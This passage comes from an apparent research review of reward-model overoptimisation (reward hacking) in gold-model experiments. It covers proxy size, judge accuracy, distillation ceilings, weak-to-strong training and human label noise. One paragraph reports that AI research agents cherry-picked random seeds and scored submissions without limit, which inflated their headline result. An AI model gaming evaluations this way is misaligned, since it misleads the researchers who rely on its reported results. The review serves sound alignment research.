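Raychev and colleagues moved furthest from the original setup. Their generative reward models read a writing prompt and two stories, then write "A" or "B". They trained two kinds from the Qwen3 family, each at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Answer-Only judges give the verdict immediately and were trained to imitate the gold model's verdicts. Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the final verdict matched the gold model's.

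The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 more pairs of human-written stories to train the proxies. Unlike the 2022 proxies, which were trained on the policy's own answers, these proxies had to judge a kind of text missing from their training data as soon as policy training began.

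During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in both orders, and the team discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved sample stories from the policy. The gold model compared them, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

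Overoptimisation also appeared here. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and Answer-Only judges, the average of the five best gold ratings in a run was 1,467 for the 4-billion judge, 1,513 for the 8-billion judge and 1,630 for the 14-billion judge. A policy rated 1,630 would be expected to win 72% of comparisons against one rated 1,467. The 14-billion judge is also nearly half the size of the gold model, so part of its lead may come from copying that model more closely. Thinking judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8-billion one (1,488) did slightly better than the 14-billion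 one (1,437).

The team also fitted Elo ratings against the logarithms of judge and policy size over 16 runs. For Answer-Only judges, doubling judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, and doubling policy size with a gain of 176. For Thinking judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit has an $R^2$ of 95%, but it uses six coefficients for 16 points, and the team present it only as a description of their runs. They did not test the 2022 formulas because their KL divergence records had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct.

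The size effect has broadly held when the task, model family and reward model type changed. Aouad and colleagues found that their law for the amount of data held for proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which adds evidence that the effect of data also appears across proxy sizes.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

On held-out stories, Thinking judges of every size agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges. But policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

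| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only lead in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they account only for variation in which story comparisons were sampled. Each row comes from a single training run per judge, and a second run with a different seed might change the numbers by more than the intervals suggest.

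The two kinds of judge were trained differently and also differ in whether they reason, so the table can't show that reasoning is harmful. A second experiment avoids this problem. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 300 steps agreed with the gold model on 82.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.2% for the version saved after 250 steps, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

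How can a judge that is right more often be a worse teacher? Raychev and colleagues offer a short calculation. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has come to favour the better story over the worse one since training began, in log-probability, and let $b$ be the constant that sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point. A correct label gives the loss $-\ln\sigma(b\Delta)$, and a wrong one gives $-\ln\sigma(-b\Delta)$. Differentiating both with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$ gives

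$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = b\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

The damage from a mistake depends on the pair, because $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ differs from pair to pair. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If one judge's mistakes are random, they push the policy in many directions and largely cancel. If the other always prefers the story with a certain kind of opening, its mistakes all push the policy the same way, and the policy will learn that opening. The team did not measure these gradients, so the calculation shows that the reversal is possible but does not establish its cause.

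Something like the second case happened when the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. The best Answer-Only policy began 94% of its stories with the same line, but the gold model still rated it above its Thinking counterpart, whose stories had fewer duplicate lines.

The gold model is itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 judge, so on unusual stories, Answer-Only proxies may agree with it for reasons unrelated to quality, such as preferences that both inherited from pretraining. The team raise this possibility and say that their ratings can't test it.

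The team ran one small check with a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, which compared the best stories from Answer-Only and Thinking training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The Answer-Only stories won 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the one with 14-billion-parameter judges. The team call the combined result, 42 of 80 or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%), inconclusive.

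The second judge's results are inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but more informative about the size of the lead. The gold ratings put the Answer-Only policies 135 and 269 points ahead in these two settings, which corresponds to expected win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80. The upper end of the second judge's interval is well below that. The second judge used different instructions and gave one verdict per pair, so a somewhat smaller lead was likely, but the margin in the table looks at least partly specific to the gold model.

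### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

These results are relevant to the 2022 hypothesis that proxy reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for it.

A reward model's loss or accuracy does not generally predict the quality of the resulting policy. Coste and colleagues found that small differences in loss between proxies with different seeds did not predict which would overoptimise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters directly on comparisons,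 with no separate proxy. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still rose and then fell as divergence increased, much as the 2022 formula describes, and declined less in the larger models. Among policies of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relationship to win rate.

Large differences in accuracy do matter. In the story-writing study, an untrained 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge agreed with the gold model on about 60% of pairs, and the trained one on about 83%. The trained judge's policy reached a peak gold rating of 803, against 542 for the untrained judge's. We would expect a weak overall correlation if accuracy separates poor reward models from decent ones but can't rank the decent ones.

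Part of the trouble is where developers measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training uses a reward model only on the training prompts and the current policy's answers, so its accuracy on a benchmark with other prompts and answers may be misleading. The judges of Raychev and colleagues are an extreme case, since they were tested on pairs of stories by people but compared stories by a language model during training. In the 2022 study, the held-out comparisons at least used answers from the initial policy.

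A narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true. Gao and colleagues compared proxies from one model family, all trained in the same way on the same kind of labels. They measured the proxies by loss, which takes confidence into account, and averaged most points over several seeds. The later evidence does not meet all of these conditions. For example, the checkpoint experiment used accuracy, and its two judges were not equally accurate. A direct test would take pairs of proxies with the same loss, one large and trained on few comparisons, the other small and trained on many, and repeat the optimisation with enough seeds to distinguish a real difference from chance.

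## What happens when the proxy is nearly as large as the gold model?

A proxy with the same architecture as the gold model could in principle rank every pair of answers as the gold model does, because it could have the same weights. With noise-free labels, its held-out loss could then fall towards zero. Best-of-n would pick the same answers with either model, so the gold score would keep rising as the policy wrote more answers, and there would be no overoptimisation. Human labels differ because no known network reproduces all of them.

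A gold-model experiment is a form of distillation, which means training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). No proxy can choose better answers, by the gold score, than the gold model itself. Proxies near this distillation ceiling have learned to copy one particular network, so a size sweep that reaches it measures only how copying improves with size.

When labels are sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities, the ceiling remains, but the loss no longer shows clearly when a proxy has reached it. In the noisy data of Aouad and colleagues, an exact copy of the gold model would agree with only 66.4% of the labels, and its loss could be as high as 0.638, not far below chance. It would still choose the same answers as the gold model.

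If gold scores are normally distributed, a proxy that copied the gold model exactly would have a nearly straight best-of-n curve, gaining 1.28 standard deviations per unit of $d$ at $n = 2$ and 1.35 at $n = 60{,}000$. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, this corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3 and a $\beta$ of about zero. They interpreted the fall in $\beta$ with proxy size as a gain in robustness, but $\beta$ would also fall if larger proxies were becoming better copies of the gold model.

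### How close have the studies come?

| Study | Gold model | Largest proxy | Ratio | Same model family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3B | 2.0 | Yes |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B | 14B | 2.3 | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 1.3B | 5.4 | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 4B | 17.5 | No |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B | 160M | 44 | No |

Only two of these studies have a proxy within a factor of five of the gold model's size, and both use proxies from the same model family as the gold model. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of similar size from the effect of similar pretraining. The ceiling is much less of a concern in the other three studies, but we learn less about size from them. Wolf and colleagues had only two proxy sizes, and Aouad and colleagues designed their experiment to study data.

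Some researchers already choose the gold model to suit the size of the proxy. In its summarisation experiments, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For proxies of 2.8 and 3 billion, it switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. That is reasonable for each experiment alone, but it makes the results hard to compare across proxy sizes, because the larger proxies learned from a different gold model.

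The parameter ratio is only a rough measure of closeness. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters into one another. A teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's loss on real text. The difference in how well the two networks could learn mattered, and their difference in size is only one part of that. By that standard, a well-trained 3-billion-parameter proxy could be closer to a poorly trained 6-billion-parameter gold model than the ratio suggests.

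### The ceiling in standard deviations

Suppose that, among one policy's answers to one prompt, the gold score $G$ and the proxy score $P$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Rescale both to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $p$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = \rho\, p$$

Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n keeps the answer whose proxy score is highest, and that score averages $m_n$, so

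$$\text{gain in gold score} = \rho\, m_n$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $m_n$ is 3.24, so choosing with the gold model itself ($\rho = 1$) gives the maximum gain of 3.24 standard deviations. Choosing with a proxy gives a fraction $\rho$ of that gain.

When the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, $\rho$ is the square root of the variance ratio used earlier to interpret $\alpha$. Inverting the formula that linked that ratio to agreement gives $\rho = \sin\left(\pi(\text{agreement} - \tfrac12)\right)$. A proxy that agrees with the gold model on 80% of pairs has $\rho = \sin(0.3\pi) = 0.81$. The answer it scores highest among 1,000 has an average gold score of $0.81 \times 3.24 = 2.62$. Selecting with the gold model would reach the same average score with only about 140 answers, so the proxy's errors mean the developer needs about 860 more samples per prompt.

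| Agreement with gold model | Correlation ρ | Gain at n = 1,000 | Added by the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.71 | 2.29 | |
| 80% | 0.81 | 2.62 | 0.33 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 2.89 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 3.08 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 3.20 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.24 | 0.04 |

If every step up in proxy size added five points of agreement, the gain in gold score would still shrink with each step, which would look like diminishing returns to size. Part of that decline would come from the gold model, since no proxy can score above 3.24. This ceiling can distort a size sweep in two directions. Large proxies look more robust than they would with human labels because they can copy the gold model, and further growth looks less useful because they have little room left to improve.

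The formula predicts a gold score that keeps rising with $n$, so where measured gold scores fall, the correlation must have weakened among the extreme answers that optimisation selects. This suggests separating the proxy's ordinary error from its failure on extreme answers by measuring $\rho$ on ordinary answers, predicting the gain as $\rho\, m_n$, and comparing that with the measured gold score. If the 80% proxy scored 1.5 at $n = 1{,}000$ instead of the predicted 2.62, the missing 1.1 would be due to failure on extreme answers.

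The ceiling of 3.24 is an idealisation. The short upper tail of Aouad and colleagues' gold scores would lower it. It would also be lower if the unit variance of Gao and colleagues' gold scores includes differences between prompts, because choosing among answers to one prompt can't exploit those differences. If a quarter of the variance were between prompts, the ceiling on their scale would be $3.24 \times \sqrt{0.75} = 2.81$.

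### Do students reach their teachers?

Even if a network can in principle copy another, training may not find the copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, or how often a student's top prediction matched its teacher's on new examples. The students' advantages included the teacher's full output probabilities and, in many runs, its exact architecture.

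The copying worked for a tiny network. Researchers trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, on 200 pictures of handwritten digits, then trained an identical network on its outputs for up to several hundred thousand pictures. The second network matched the first on more than 99% of test images.

Students did not closely match their teachers in larger settings. On an image classification task with 100 categories, a 20-layer ResNet-20 student matched a teacher with the same architecture on only 77% of test images. A 56-layer version stayed below 80% even with a much larger training set. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in sentiment analysis of film reviews. When the teacher was an ensemble of networks, making the student bigger had very little effect on fidelity.

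The ResNet-20 student didn't fully match its teacher even on the training images. The two agreed on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. A student that can't match its teacher on the examples it was trained on won't match it on new ones. Only changing the student's initial weights helped. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student started from a blend of 37.5% the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones. When the teacher's final weights made up 25% or less of the blend, the student ended up in a different, worse solution. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference.

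If reward models behaved the same way, the ceiling would worry us less, because larger proxies would not become much better copies of the gold model and copying could not explain why they hold up better under optimisation. The limited evidence from reward models also points to incomplete copying. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with its 32-billion-parameter gold model on about 83% of pairs, even though the two came from the same family.

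The comparison may not hold, though, because Stanton and colleagues' students started from random weights or something close to them, while reward models start from pretrained language models. A proxy that started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the gold model would technically share the teacher's starting point, which didn't help the image classifiers. But a language model does most of its learning before reward-model training, so that checkpoint may already be close to the gold model's final weights, and starting close to the teacher's final weights did help the classifiers. An experiment could settle this by training a proxy from the gold model's own pretrained checkpoint and measuring how often the two agree. None of the studies in the table above includes a proxy as large as its gold model.

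### One bit per comparison

Most distillation research uses teachers that give the student far more information than a gold model does. Busbridge and colleagues' teachers gave the student a probability for every possible next token at every position in the text, and some of their models trained on as many as 512 billion tokens. A gold model gives one bit per comparison, so Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training labels contain at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, of information about the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter network.

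So little information can't convey all of a gold model's peculiarities, only simple ones such as a bias toward long answers, which a few hundred labels are enough to show. If a proxy also shares the gold model's subtler errors, they probably come from similar pretraining. The table's family column is therefore at least as important as its ratio column, because these errors would be present whatever labels the proxy trained on.

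Two findings from language-model distillation seem at first to bear on the ceiling. The first is the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes a fixed-size student worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, found that the best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. The pattern continued at larger scale. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 28.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when distilled from Llama 2 7B and 26.8% when distilled from Llama 2 13B, although the 13B teacher scored 55% and the 7B teacher 46%.

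Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that a gold model should be 2.5 times the size of its proxies. The researchers made each student by cutting parts out of its teacher, so it began with some of the teacher's weights. They measured students against real text and public tests, whereas a gold-model experiment measures proxies against the gold model, which acts as the teacher. They also suggest that the capacity gap may stop mattering when the teacher gives plain labels instead of probabilities, and a gold model gives plain labels.

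A related result probably does carry over. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher grew with the teacher's ability in every case. A stronger teacher is harder to imitate, even when imitating it makes the student worse on real text. So a fixed set of proxies should fall further below the ceiling when the gold model is stronger.

Some students also outperformed their teachers. This can be measured in language modelling because both networks are tested on real text, but not in a gold-model experiment, where the gold model's own scores are the standard.

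### When the proxy is larger than the gold model

In the discussion under leogao's post about the 2022 paper, the reader who expected a very large, well-trained proxy to match the gold model added that in practice it is better to assume the proxy is much smaller. A separate body of research studies the reverse case.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed weak-to-strong generalization as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the weak supervisor, learns a task from true labels. It then labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those imperfect labels. Researchers test both on true labels and ask whether the larger model has done better than its supervisor. They often report the performance gap recovered:

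$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The strong ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 64% and the strong ceiling is 70%, the PGR is 0.4.

A gold-model experiment scores a proxy by its agreement with the gold model, so it can penalize a large proxy for correcting the gold model's mistakes. Suppose the gold model prefers the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A larger proxy trained on its labels disagrees with it on 10 pairs and is right on 7 of those, so the proxy prefers the better answer in 74 pairs. The experiment would report 90% accuracy for this proxy and rank it below an exact copy of the gold model, which is right on only 70 pairs. If a policy trained against this proxy lost gold score, its answers might still have improved.

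How much this matters depends on how often large students correct their supervisors. Burns and colleagues' work and several later papers reported encouraging results, but Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found that the gains for reward models are often small and transfer poorly to other datasets. They trained reward models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on one half of a preference dataset, had them label the other half, and trained 8-billion-parameter students on those labels. They then tested the students on the same dataset and on others of the same broad kind, such as several about harmlessness.

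One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. The team proposed penalising the student when its internal representation of an answer drifts far from that of the original pretrained model. This penalty did best, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with it, a student trained on one helpfulness dataset beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on a second dataset but fell 2.61 points behind on a third.

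PGR can also mislead when there is almost no gap to recover. In one Qwen setting it was 1,537.5%, meaning that the student beat its supervisor by about fifteen times as much as the same large model did when trained on the dataset's own labels. This implies that the extra size helped very little there. Le and colleagues therefore also report the raw differences in accuracy.

Better training methods may recover much more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion to predict preferences between chat answers. Two team members spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI research agents, working in parallel for five days, found a method that recovered 0.97. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for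 scoring without limit and the team caught them cherry-picking random seeds. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

Gold-model experiments train their proxies in the ordinary way, without weak-to-strong methods. A larger proxy trained this way would probably improve on its gold model by a few points at most, so real improvements that appear as falls in gold score are likely to be a minor problem. The problem would grow if developers started using weak-to-strong methods to train proxies.

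### Checking for the ceiling

The easiest check is to plot a direct-gold curve. After a best-of-n experiment, researchers already have the gold score of every answer in the pool. They can sort the pool by gold score instead of proxy score and run the same estimator again to get the highest gold score that any proxy could have reached at each $n$. This needs no new answers and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the gold model reached 2.9 at $n = 1{,}000$ and the largest proxy reached 2.7, even a perfect proxy could add only 0.2, so a flat trend among the largest proxies would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

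The equivalent for reinforcement learning is to train one more policy with the gold model as its reward, which requires a full training run. Raychev and colleagues treat updates based on the gold model's own verdicts as the ideal case for their method, but the largest judge in their sweep has 14 billion parameters. A run with the 32-billion-parameter gold model as judge would show how much more they could have gained from larger judges.

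A direct-gold curve doesn't show whether proxies improve because they are large or because they are close to the gold model in size. To separate the two, researchers could train each of the 2022 proxies, which range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model and again on labels from a 60-billion-parameter one that learned from the same human comparisons. If only the ratio mattered, the 3-billion proxy would have the same $\beta$ against the larger gold model as the 300-million proxy has against the smaller one. If only proxy size mattered, each proxy's $\beta$ would be the same against both. The results would probably fall in between, because the larger gold model should be harder for every proxy to imitate. If $\beta$ headed for zero as proxies neared 6 billion parameters with the smaller gold model but not with the larger one, that would point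 to copying.

Using gold and proxy models from different families tests for inherited preferences. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies, so a shared family can't explain their results on data. But they had no Qwen gold model for comparison, so they could not measure how much a shared family would have changed those results. Raychev and colleagues used a second judge with 235 billion parameters, but it came from the same family as their gold model, and they say it doesn't count as a cross-family replication.

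A control used by Stanton and colleagues would fit this comparison well. To check whether a student agreed with its teacher simply because both were good at the task, they trained a second student on the outputs of a different, independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did. For reward models, the same control would involve training some proxies on labels from gold model A and others on labels from gold model B, then scoring both sets against A. If the two sets agree with A about equally, the proxies have learned something that both gold models share. If A's own proxies agree with it much more, they have picked up preferences peculiar to A.

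The control doesn't show whether two gold models agree because they share good judgment or a common bias. Raychev and colleagues raised the hypothesis that judges fall back on preferences inherited from pretraining when answers are unusual. To look for such a bias, they suggest comparing the gold model with its parent, the same 32-billion-parameter network before fine-tuning, on pairs of human stories and on pairs from early and late in policy training. If agreement rises as the policy moves away from human writing, that would support the hypothesis, but they note that it wouldn't show whether people would like the stories less.

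## What does a gold model leave out of human judgment?

A gold model is a network that gives every answer a fixed score, and replacing it with another gold model doesn't change that. Human labelers make mistakes, disagree with one another and sometimes approve of an answer that doesn't do what they wanted. Most of these differences make a trend look better when measured against a gold model than it would against people.

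### Random mistakes shrink every gain

Suppose a reward model prefers the better answer in a share $a$ of comparisons, and a labeler picks the wrong answer at random in a share $\eta$ of them. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

Coste and colleagues flip 25% of the labels in their noisy-label experiments, so $\eta = 0.25$. Against these labels, a perfect reward model measures 75% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time measures 70%. The factor $1-2\eta$ is one half, so measured gains are half as large as real ones, and an improvement from 80% to 90% appears as 65% to 70%.

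The loss behaves in a similar way. With error-free labels, the lowest possible loss is zero. With a quarter of them flipped, it is

$$-0.25\ln 0.25 - 0.75\ln 0.75 = 0.56 \text{ nats}$$

A reward model that performs at chance has a loss of 0.693 nats, which is only 0.13 nats higher than a perfect model's. Reducing the loss by only 0.02 nats, from 0.60 to 0.58, therefore closes about half of the remaining gap.

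A human-labeled study of the same proxies would therefore show a flatter trend than a gold-model study, even if the proxies improved just as much. Detecting the trend would also take more data. At this noise level, telling an 88% accurate reward model from a 90% accurate one takes about nine times as many test comparisons as it does with gold labels, if each model has its own test set.

The flip rate $\eta$ is easy to confuse with the rate at which two people disagree. If two people each flip a quarter of their labels independently, they disagree on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$ of pairs. A disagreement rate of 25% implies that each person flips about 15%. Coste and colleagues based their flip rate of 25% on agreement rates of 60–75%, which correspond to flip rates between 15% and 28%, so their choice is plausible but near the noisy end.

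Researchers can also invert the formula to correct measured agreement for labeler noise. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 16%. Correcting for it raises the reward models' agreement with labelers outside the training set from 69.6% to about 80%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies the same correction to a task with three possible verdicts, raising a model's agreement with people from 60.3% to 68.9%.

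Both corrections assume that every item is equally prone to error, which is doubtful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but gives each comparison its own flip rate. It estimates that rate from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is to a language model, and the gap between their rewards.

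Uneven noise can hide far more than half of a gain. In a hypothetical test set, half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 45%, so the average is 25%. A larger proxy improves from 60% to 80% on the hard pairs and stays the same on the easy ones, which raises its true accuracy by 10 points. On the hard pairs the factor $1-2\eta$ is only 0.1, so measured accuracy rises by 2 points there and 1 point overall. With uniform noise of 25%, it would have risen by 5 points overall.

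### Gold, proxy and people in a chain

The formula also works when the imperfect labeler is the gold model itself. In the story-writing study of Raychev and colleagues, the gold model matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a 4-billion-parameter proxy matched the gold model on 83%. If their errors are independent, the proxy picks the story with more votes in

$$0.83 \times 0.79 + 0.17 \times 0.21 = 69\%$$

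of pairs. Each further 10 points of agreement with the gold model would be worth 5.8 points of agreement with the votes.

The proxy disagrees with the gold model on 17% of pairs. Each disagreement is a new mistake if the gold model matched human judgment on that pair, and a correction if it didn't. The proxy's agreement with humans therefore depends on which pairs these are, and the two models' errors are rarely independent.

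| Where the proxy disagrees with the gold model | Proxy matches the votes |
|---|---|
| Only where the gold model was right | 62% |
| Equally often where it was right and wrong | 69% |
| Mostly on hard pairs, where the gold model also errs most | 75% |
| Only where the gold model was wrong | 96% |

In the third row, half the pairs are easy and half are hard. On the easy half, the gold model is right 97% of the time and the proxy agrees with it 98% of the time. On the hard half, the figures are 61% and 68%. Errors probably do cluster this way, because close pairs are difficult for any judge, so the independent estimate may be too low. It would also be too low if the gold model's mistakes were one-off accidents that the proxy doesn't reproduce, as happens when weak-to-strong training succeeds. A proxy with the same biases as the gold model moves towards the first row, because it copies the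 gold model's mistakes and its disagreements fall on pairs the gold model got right.

Raychev and colleagues measured both rates on the same 1,000 story pairs, so a count of how often the proxy matches the votes could replace the estimate.

Gains in gold score are also smaller when judged by human votes. In the normal model used earlier to work out the distillation ceiling, the gold model's 79% agreement with the votes corresponds to a correlation of 0.79, and correlations multiply when errors are independent. A proxy that improves from 80% to 90% agreement with the gold model gains 0.46 standard deviations of gold score at best-of-1,000, but 0.36 when judged by the votes. Independent errors shrink every gain by the same proportion, so they make a trend shallower without changing its shape.

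How much shallower it is depends heavily on the gold model and the task. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human verdicts on chatbot answers, leaving out ties.

| Prompts | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

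If the public model served as gold for coding, a proxy that gained 10 points of agreement with it would gain only 1.5 points of agreement with people. The samples are small (the 57.3% has a margin of error of about seven points either way), and some of the mismatch is noise in the human verdicts. Still, two gold models could produce equally smooth scaling curves even if gains measured against one carried over to people several times as well as gains measured against the other.

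### People are not one judge plus noise

Random labeling mistakes average out, but much human disagreement is not random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels replaced at random still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Even after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of cases. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long, so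 preferring the shorter one would not be a labeling error.

Reward models largely miss this kind of disagreement, favouring one answer about as strongly when annotators are split as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model that gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where the annotators agreed, and 0.76 on pairs that most of them had called a tie. A gold model trained on such data will therefore have strong preferences on matters of taste, and noise-free labels will train the proxies to treat those preferences as correct. A larger proxy that learns them better will gain agreement and gold score, but perhaps half of the people involved would see no improvement.

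Some group preferences can't be represented by a single score. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any scores a reward model gives the three answers will contradict at least one of these majorities. A gold model's labels never form such a cycle, so a large enough proxy could in principle learn all of them.

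The human agreement rates that researchers use as a ceiling can overstate how much people agree. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five people compared AI-generated graphic designs, reports that a single rater matches the panel 74.1% of the time. This calculation counts the rater's own vote as part of the panel, so five people tossing coins would score 68.75%. The panels therefore agreed only slightly more than chance. A gold model for graphic design would turn this weak agreement into a complete and consistent ranking.

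People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in technical phrasing.

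Annotators who contradicted themselves less rated content as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Part of this link may be arithmetic, because a person who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings, not comparisons, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models.

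The effect of collecting more comparisons depends on whether labeling errors are random or systematic. Suppose each label on a certain kind of pair has a 40% chance of being wrong at random. A majority of 101 labels will be right about 98% of the time. If the wording of the question instead leads 60% of people to the worse answer, the same majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Experiments with random flips, including those with labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities, can only show the first pattern, in which more comparisons bring the proxy closer to the truth. They can't show the proxy learning a systematic error more closely as comparisons are added.

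Length is often suspected of influencing human preferences, but the evidence is mixed. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs of deliberately different quality, then rewrote the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer. It estimates that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better output went with length. It cautions that this need not be a bias, since better outputs may be longer for good reason. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no such pattern. The answers people preferred and those they rejected had the same average length, 49.5.

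If human labellers prefer longer answers, a gold model trained on their judgments can learn that preference, and the experiment then counts length as quality. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, optimised policies wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been better. A gold model that gives higher scores to long answers would count some of that extra length as improvement, so the gold curve would peak too late.

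### Blind spots from the same pretraining

A proxy can also agree with a gold model because both started from similar language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship.

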